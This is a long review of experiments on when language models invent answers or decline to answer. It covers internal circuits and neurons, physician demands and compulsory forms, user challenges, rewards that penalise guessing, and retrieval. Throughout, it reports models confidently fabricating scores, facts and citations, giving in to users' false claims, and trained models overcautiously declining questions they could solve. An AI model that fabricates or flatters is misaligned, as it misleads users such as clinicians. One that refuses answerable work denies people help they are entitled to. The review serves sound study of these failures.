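Amplification reduced one kind of error but increased the other by almost the same amount, as we would expect from making the models generally bolder or more cautious. It didn't make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Extreme amplification had less symmetrical effects. Amplifying the parts that promote answering to ten times their normal strength almost eliminated false abstention, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the parts that promote declining were amplified a thousand times.

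The early parts of the models that promote answering also carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these parts, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from declining to answering and only 3.4% flipping the other way. The margin's AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.03 when they removed the later parts that promote declining. A developer who simply weakened the early parts could therefore make hallucination worse.

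The added classifier raised the models' share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A classifier of the same size that read randomly chosen parts outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of parts matters. But most of the gain came from fewer false abstentions, and the classifier would still have let the models answer 24.5% of the unanswerable questions. That figure, also in the table, assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the published averages imply. In a clinical or legal tool, answering an unanswerable question is usually a more serious error than abstaining from an answerable one.

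The average gain was smaller, at 6.9 points, on two benchmarks the classifier hadn't seen. These tests also included two larger models. Nguyen and colleagues don't address wrong answers to answerable questions. A classifier that reads only internal signals would probably miss many errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, because they look so much like correct recall.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

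In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at much smaller units, the individual neurons inside the feedforward blocks. They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion weights, asking each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without declining. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from neuron activity during the key words of the answer. The training penalised the classifier for using many neurons, so it kept only the most useful ones.

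Classifiers could predict hallucination fairly well from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. On new answers to trivia questions, they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They often worked on made-up subjects too, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Accuracy on these reached 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

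Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as cats having feathers, to adopt false claims in a supplied text, and to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. The researchers infer that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. If so, hallucination and sycophancy would have a common cause inside the model. The effect wasn't always steady, though. As the neurons' activity was increased in Gemma 3 4B, the model gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often.

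The classifiers also predicted hallucination in the base versions of the models, and post-training had changed these neurons relatively little. Both findings fit the theory that guessing begins in pretraining. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons doesn't control hallucination well enough while keeping the model useful.

A replication supports the finding that these neurons predict hallucination, but gives less support to the claim that they cause it. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, applied a slightly stricter version of the method to Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. On Gemma, the classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Switching the neurons off slightly lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia, by 2.4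 points from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions, by 0.9 points.

Even these effects are hard to interpret. With random neurons from the same layers, Gemma's accuracy was 48.2%, so general disruption could explain more than half of its 2.4-point drop. The scoring also counted explicit refusals as wrong answers, so some of the drop might come from Gemma refusing more often. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with false premises or user challenges, so the claim about compliance remains unreplicated.

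They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of a neuron the classifier hadn't selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier limited to a few neurons will keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The signal therefore seems to be spread over a larger group of neurons, and the method picks out only a few of them.

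A detector built on such neurons may also fail when the subject changes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five open models in six domains, including law and finance. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain where they were trained but 0.563 in another, which is close to chance. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with scores from 0.626 to 0.868, perhaps because all their datasets were short factual questions. A detector trained on trivia may therefore not work on case law.

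### Larger models and harder tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can't inspect or alter the weights of most commercial ones. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues extended the behavioural evidence to larger models, including GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, recorded the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with an added option to decline.

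GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions the second time. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the total to 13.4%, but its right answers fell by more percentage points, from 63.7% to 30.0%. The prompt may have encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The model's original confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their general difficulty was. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

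Because Gemma 3 27B's weights are public, Kumaran and colleagues could also alter its internal state. Shifting that state from low to high confidence cut the share of questions the model declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but it's less clear that the signal is pure confidence. The researchers derived it by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with cases where the preference was slight, so the signal may partly encode the decision to answer. Models also differ in how they use confidence. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, too few for the researchers to analyse.

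Choosing one of five numbers is still much simpler than filling in an assessment from pages of case notes. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours to understand the circuits behind prompts of only tens of words. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured also describes only the first token of the reply, and in a long report a model can invent a detail many paragraphs later.

None of these studies traced how an insistent user or a required field changes the model's internal signals. Such pressure might suppress the "can't answer" features or strengthen the early push towards an answer. Testing this would require recording a model's internal activity on the same unanswerable question with and without the pressure.

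## Experiments that press a model for an answer

Researchers can measure how pressure affects a model's answers without access to its weights. They ask the same question with and without the pressure and count how often the model invents something. The count means little unless they are sure the model had no grounds for an answer. This makes the pain recordings that De and Pavuluri used in August 2026 valuable.

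### Scoring pain from neutral sentences

The language models had to score volunteers' pain from transcripts of neutral sentences. De and Pavuluri had tested a simple classifier only on speakers absent from its training data, and it detected some sign of pain in the sound of the voices but none in the words. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC was 0.553 to 0.662 with the sound and 0.418 to 0.504 with the words. Only the second interval includes chance, which is 0.5.

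Every request to the language models asked for a pain score, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no entry for abstaining. When the request applied no pressure, six of the seven models abstained on at least 99% of the neutral transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, abstained on 91%. Its rate fell to 58% when the prompt no longer mentioned that abstaining was acceptable. When a volunteer had said the number aloud, the models extracted it correctly 94% to 100% of the time, so they weren't abstaining on everything.

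De and Pavuluri then applied three kinds of pressure, each in three wordings, to 51 neutral transcripts, one from each volunteer. In one kind, a physician demanded a number and ruled out refusal. In another, the prompt cited intake notes of significant pain. In the last, the user offered an estimate: "I would put the speaker at about an 8 out of 10". A score counts as confident in the table if the model gave it a confidence of at least 0.7.

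| Model | Abstained, no pressure | Abstained, physician's demand (range across wordings) | Confident score, physician's demand | Confident score, user's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 99% |
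| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the transcripts under one wording of the physician's demand, on all of them under another, and on about 53% under the third, a figure inferred from its average. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reported that GPT-5.2 always resists authority, or that it usually gives in.

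### Forced hedges and confident fabrication

A model that stops abstaining can still report low confidence in its answer. When GPT-5.2 gave the physician a score, its average confidence was 0.27. De and Pavuluri treat such answers as hedges and use the term "confident fabrication" only for scores with a confidence of at least 0.7. When the physician demanded a score, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated confidently in 76% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53%, while no other model exceeded 15%. For one transcript that mentioned "10 inches", a model gave a pain score of 10 with a confidence of 1.

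A forced hedge isn't strictly a hallucination, because the model doesn't state it confidently, but it can still do harm. The models that hedged tended to choose the lowest pain score, so if a hospital's software keeps the score and drops the confidence, the record will show a patient in almost no pain. The confidence is also self-reported and may not match the model's internal uncertainty.

De and Pavuluri conclude that confident fabrication is a robust failure of two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. However, when the user suggested an estimate of 8, GPT-4o mini fabricated confidently in 42% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 10%. With the intake notes, no model did so in more than 16% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B is clearly the weakest, but which other models fail depends on the kind of pressure.

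### Forms that leave no room for doubt

A model can hedge only if the answer format allows it to. Usman tested this in July 2026 with support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list and supply a representative quotation. It invented a sentiment in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text, where it could write that no quote was available. When Usman supplied a transcript, the model filled in every field correctly.

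One remedy is to add "insufficient evidence" to the list. In Usman's test with the social-media post whose replies were missing, this worked for GPT-5.5, which invented nothing in 40 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 still invented a reaction in 9% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90%, and the nine open models in 60% to 100%. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that restricts their output to text that fits the template. In about 200 trials, they never chose that option for sentiment, themes or a typical reaction. They were able to produce it, since they chose it 12 times for the level of controversy.

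Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete the compulsory template in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Refusing avoids invention, but a program that expects a completed template will treat the reply as a malfunction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 readily invented public reactions but refused to complete the template in all 20 trials with untranscribed calls. A model's behavior on one form may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

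### Invented details in clinical cases

A false detail in a question can lead a model to hallucinate even when the user doesn't demand an answer. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an experiment that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in August 2025. They wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to leading language models. The models routinely explained the made-up term as if it were real. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

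Newer models haven't necessarily improved. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. This large drop suggests that GPT-5 can usually recognise that something is wrong but doesn't act on it by default. A warning might also make a model doubt real but rare conditions, but a test that uses only fake details can't measure this.

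*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports a similar test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, run in May and June 2026. Of the 100 orthodontic questions, 45 named something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones. About 90% of the 500 answers contained some unsupported content, most often a citation that the researchers couldn't verify. In 65 answers, or 13%, there was an error that could change treatment, such as a confident description of a non-existent protocol. Because of how Allaf and Ozcan defined these errors, they came largely from the 45 questions with an invented element. If all of them did, the error rate on those questions was 29%.

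In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports on a study of 20 models and more than three million queries, in which the models accepted false medical statements more readily when they appeared to come from doctors than from social media. Trusting doctors more is sensible when their statements are true, but it makes an error in a doctor's note especially likely to spread. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models material that already contained hallucinations, as happens when a model rereads its own mistakes in a long conversation. This consistently reduced their performance. Larger models corrected the hallucinations more often, but corrections were still rare.

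### Missing facts, brevity and confident users

Some questions lack a fact that the answer depends on. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

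Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one medical dataset. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 to 405 billion weights made almost no difference. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of them reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning models often made up information missing from the questions, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

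A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many false abstentions. The judge model used to identify abstentions matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

Asking a model to be brief can also weaken its resistance to misinformation. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, with some questions based on satire and other false content. One question presupposed that a foreign country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A sample answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders. The researchers compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance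 to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that rejecting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

They also varied how confidently the user stated a false claim, from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to reject the confident versions, by up to 15%. In another test, the models had to call a software tool, but the user had left out a value the tool needed. As with Usman's compulsory fields, the models tended to invent the value instead of withholding the call.

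### Challenging an answer

A user can also press a model after it has answered by saying that the answer is wrong. If the model then confidently replaces a correct answer with a false one, the challenge has produced a hallucination. But a challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake, and tests that count only changes from right to wrong answers don't measure this benefit.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in November 2026, using multiple-choice questions and four small open models. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Lee writes the resulting change in accuracy as:

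change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so with long replies it gained 0.34 × 43.2 and lost 0.66 × 13.6, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. With short replies, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

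The formula also shows why challenges are riskier for accurate systems. A tool that is right 95% of the time benefits from being challenged only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. High confidence doesn't fully protect right answers. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of those to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

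Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight larger and more recent models in October 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user asked one of 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times. On common facts, the models ended up with the false answer in 1.3% of conversations. On quantities that nobody could know, they asserted the user's value in 8.0% of conversations on average, but the rate was zero for Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 5 and 35.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

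On logic puzzles, models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time if they couldn't, so most of these concessions replaced the model's own unreliable answer with the user's. When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, neither gave in once in 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations.

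This seems to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that more reasoning didn't help models abstain and sometimes made them worse at it. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' puzzles had solutions that longer reasoning could find, whereas no amount of reasoning can find a dog's weight if the owner never mentioned it. The models in the two experiments are also more than a year apart, so newer reasoning models may handle missing facts better.

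### Comparing the kinds of pressure

Yang and colleagues compared 13 ways of pushing the same answer, including plain repetition, appeals to authority and expressions of despair. Across all tasks, plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, emotional appeals in 13.2% and fallacious arguments in 12.9%. They also fitted a statistical model to predict when a language model would give in, which had a total of 0.523 on a measure of fit. Leaving out the type of task lowered that figure by 0.485, leaving out the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the style of pressure lowered it by only 0.009.

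Every conversation contained a push, so the last figure compares only styles of pushing and doesn't show that pressure is harmless. The figure for tasks depends on which tasks the researchers included. Some were personal choices, where the models endorsed the user's preference in 77.0% of conversations, but endorsing a preference isn't a hallucination.

De and Pavuluri found much larger effects of wording, but they changed more of the prompt. Yang and colleagues varied only what came before the sentence that pushed the answer, and their users never ruled out abstaining. GPT-5.2's large shifts in the pain experiment were also almost entirely between abstaining and hedging, and it confidently fabricated only 1% of the time under the physician's demand.

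Usman's templates had the largest effect of any manipulation on a recent model, raising GPT-5.5's rate of invention from 2% to 100%. The physician's demand raised confident fabrication by Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 53%. Brevity and a confident tone had smaller effects in *Phare*, of no more than 20%. This suggests that removing the option to abstain is more dangerous than pushing harder, but the ranking is tentative because nobody has tested all these pressures on the same models and counted the same errors.

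The wording of a challenge can also mix two kinds of pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a challenge from an earlier benchmark that combines a statement that the model is wrong with the demand "Just give me the correct answer with a CONCISE response!!!" If a model changes its answer, the cause could be the doubt, the demand for brevity or the exclamation marks, so the researchers designed versions that remove these elements separately. This matters because Lee's results show that a short reply can hide a model's ability to correct itself.

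*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) also has people rate how strong each pressure statement is. It includes a neutral control, "Please double-check your answer", to separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of being pushed. Using three wordings for each kind of pressure, as in the pain experiment, is a clear improvement on using one, but three wordings are not a representative sample of what physicians type.

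These experiments also do not show how often such pressure occurs in practice. Allaf and Ozcan describe their questions as a stress test and warn against reading the results as rates for ordinary use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review from May 2026, classes Omar's 2025 experiment with invented details as unlike real-world use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. That seems right about the method, although honest users also misremember drug names and copy errors from old notes. At a 65% failure rate, false details would cause errors in about one clinical question in 1,500 if they appeared in one in a thousand, and in about one in 15 if they appeared in one in ten.

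## Experiments that reward or penalise guessing in training

The models in the pressure experiments had learned to guess before anyone put pressure on them. If a different reward in training could remove that habit, systems would have less need for checks outside the model. Since 2025, several groups have tried this, mostly on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The new rewards can cut errors sharply, but the trained models also decline questions they could have answered.

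### How a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times. A program or a judge model scores the replies, and the training algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so the reward can make abstention rarer but never more common. If any reply in the group is right, the algorithm makes the abstentions less likely along with the errors. If none is right, all the replies score the same and the algorithm favours none of them.

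In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect by testing four open models on unanswerable questions before and after training on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In one question, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original puzzle says that the numbers start at 1, but the test version leaves this out, so many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

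Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three ended at 1% or below. The training weakened abstention even though the prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the smallest declined only 4%. Accuracy on answerable maths problems mostly fell by no more than five percentage points, but by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems.

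On answerable problems, Shi and colleagues still gave abstentions and errors the same score of zero, so guessing could raise the score of a model that couldn't solve the problem. Their training teaches a model to recognise when a problem lacks information, which is different from abstaining when the model itself lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday.

### Putting a price on errors

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. With a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain. More generally, if an error costs λ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds:

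λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 91% when λ is 10.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. An abstention therefore beats the group's average reward whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones. For comparison, they also trained versions with a two-way reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without any documents. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

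| Model | Training | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-way reward | 70.6% | 28.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 12.9% | 18.6% | 68.5% |

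The two-way reward produced the most right answers and the most errors. Relative to that, the three-way reward lowered Llama's right answers by 5.7 points and its errors by 42.8 points, so it avoided between seven and eight errors for each right answer lost. For Qwen, the ratio was about six to one. Most people running a clinical or legal tool would accept either trade, though the Qwen model trained this way answers fewer than a third of the questions.

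As the penalty for wrong answers rises, a model gives up more right answers for each error it avoids. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult maths problems with different values of the penalty, λ. With no penalty, the model got 11.4% of problems wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and left 87.6% of answers right, about one percentage point fewer than with no penalty. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each error avoided.

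Stating the penalty in the prompt did not achieve what training did. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they could abstain and would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

### When the penalty silences the model

A penalty can also stop a model from answering anything. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple matching rule, their model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong, even with a penalty of only 1. This may have happened because a rule that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording makes answering look riskier than it is.

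Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* how a model can stop answering even questions it can solve. If it starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer. Because the same weights are used for easy and hard questions, it then answers fewer of both. Each further adjustment is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, so training does very little to make the model start answering again once it has almost stopped.

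Developers usually add a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but it may not prevent this, because Che and colleagues prove that its effect on the tendency to answer shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

The training algorithm can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. Many versions divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. When only one reply in a group attempts an answer, this division gives a 4.5-point penalty for an error the same effect as a 1-point penalty. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 82% sure would end up with a threshold of 50%.

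The proofs cover simplified models and don't apply directly to an ordinary language model. But in one experiment, within ten training updates, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions it could still solve. Abstention isn't always permanent. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later.

### Scoring stated confidence

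Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and letting developers set the threshold for releasing answers afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already devised a reward of this kind:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities.

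A model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30% confidence, and −0.27 if it reports 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. In general, a model that reports the true probability p that its answer is right earns p² on average, so the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, often with some necessary paragraphs missing. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model was 63.0% accurate with a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.03.

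This model doesn't abstain, so it was wrong about as often as before. Its stated confidence helps only if someone acts on it. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.40 before training. An error of 0.21 is still large, since it could mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right only about 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

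### Better answers or better abstention

A trained model can lower its error rate by giving more right answers or by choosing better when to abstain, and most studies don't separate the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated them in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) by comparing systems that answered the same share of questions. They trained three open models with the three-way reward. They also gave the original versions of those models an outside filter, which withheld an answer when repeated attempts disagreed.

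The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined and 84.6% of those that the filter declined. The trained models were therefore no better than the filter at choosing which questions to decline, and their remaining advantage came from answering more accurately. About 16% of the questions that the trained models declined were false abstentions, because the original models had answered them correctly.

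Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and added a filter that read their internal states. Across 27 comparisons, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than the three-way reward, and it did better in 17 of them. The advantage is small, but it is much easier to adjust how often a model answers with the filter's threshold than with the reward. When Zhang and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, the share of questions answered usually varied by less than five points. The same change had a larger effect for Wei and colleagues, raising abstention from 15.4% to 33.7% on questions that came with web pages.

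Not all the evidence favours outside thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues found that whenever errors on maths problems were penalised, their abstaining models scored better than a model trained to state its confidence. This may be because a filter that reads internal states can use information that stated confidence omits.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward schemes on Qwen3-14B, training each version three times. The differences between schemes changed direction from one run to the next. Researchers who train each version only once could therefore mistake chance for an effect of the reward.

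### New subjects

Wei and colleagues trained their models on only one of the four question sets in the table, and errors fell on all four. Their Llama model also made fewer errors on school maths (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. An older method, which trains a model to copy "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had got wrong, transferred much less well. After training with that method, the same Llama model abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems, most of which it could solve before the training.

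The maths training by Shi and colleagues seems to have carried over to factual questions even more strongly. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions after this training, compared with 1% after ordinary training. But Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on maths, so the model may have become reluctant to answer factual questions in general. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with three billion weights became better at abstaining in most of the eight domains tested, with small losses of accuracy in some.

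Terven and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia and told it to answer only when its chance of being right was above a stated threshold of 65% or 85%. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, the version with the best trivia score answered only 10% and got nearly half of those wrong. Strict automatic grading exaggerates this error rate, but a model that never answered would have scored higher under the study's scoring rule.

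The right share of unanswerable training questions also seems to depend on the task. A share of 10% worked for three of the maths models, but it does not work for every task. *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026) trained models that search for information before answering. When 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, the models declined only 6% of test questions. At 30%, they declined 52%, and accuracy fell to 30.5%, from 47.2% with no unanswerable questions in training.

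### Insistent users and remaining errors

Shi, Wei, Mohamadi, Terven and their colleagues tested their trained models with prompts that allowed abstention, so their results don't show what happens when a physician rules out abstention, as in the pain experiment. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) comes closer, though it tests general-purpose models. When the evidence didn't settle a question, a user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 points in Qwen3.5. This increase may not show resistance to pressure, because the user also asked the models to confirm the claim, and the study counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention. A confident earlier answer in the assistant's own voice lowered abstention in Gemma by 32 points.

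Commercial models are harder to assess because companies publish little about the rewards they use. Fan and colleagues still found hallucinations in about 30% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 made with web search, despite any changes Anthropic and OpenAI had made by early 2026.

Even the successful experiments leave some errors, and nothing in the system stops them from reaching the reader. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Wei and colleagues' Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer the other 15.5%. Training had made these wrong answers much rarer.

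## Experiments that add retrieval or memory

Rewards can teach a model to abstain, but they can't supply a fact that its weights lack. Retrieval can supply that fact by fetching a document when someone asks the question. With the right document in its prompt, a model has less need to guess, and the best systems with search make few errors on short factual questions. Long answers with citations are much harder, mainly because models cite real sources for claims those sources don't support.

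### How retrieval works and fails

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant what dose of an antibiotic the hospital's guidelines recommend for adults with kidney disease. The system turns the question into a query, such as "antibiotic dose adults renal impairment". A search program compares the query with a collection of documents, which may be the hospital's own guidelines or the web. Some programs match words. Others convert the query and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

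A search usually finds more text than the model can use, so a selection step keeps the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer and citations one token at a time, as it would without the documents. The passages affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the next tokens, usually by a lot, so no step copies a drug dose, for example, directly from a guideline into the answer.

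This process can fail in three ways. The search may return the guideline for children instead of the right one. The search may find the right guideline, but the model gives a dose it learned in pretraining. Or the model may take the correct dose from the guideline but add that treatment should last seven days, which isn't in the guideline. A reader is least likely to notice the last error, because the citation is real and the dose is correct.

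A simple formula shows how these failures combine:

errors = r × u + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

r is the share of questions for which the system finds the right document. u is the share of answers that ignore the document or go beyond it when the system finds it, and a is the share of questions on which the model abstains when the system doesn't. The formula counts every answer given without the right document as an error, which is appropriate if lucky guesses count as unsupported.

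Suppose the system finds the document 90% of the time, 5% of the resulting answers are unfaithful to it, and the model abstains on 60% of the misses. Unfaithful answers make up 4.5% of the total and guesses make up 4%, so the error rate is 8.5%. If a doctor's insistence cuts abstention on misses to 20%, guesses double to 8% and the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the search works as well as before. Improving the search so that it finds the document 95% of the time would lower the error rate under pressure to 8.75%, which is still slightly higher than the original system's rate without pressure.

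### When the page lacks the answer

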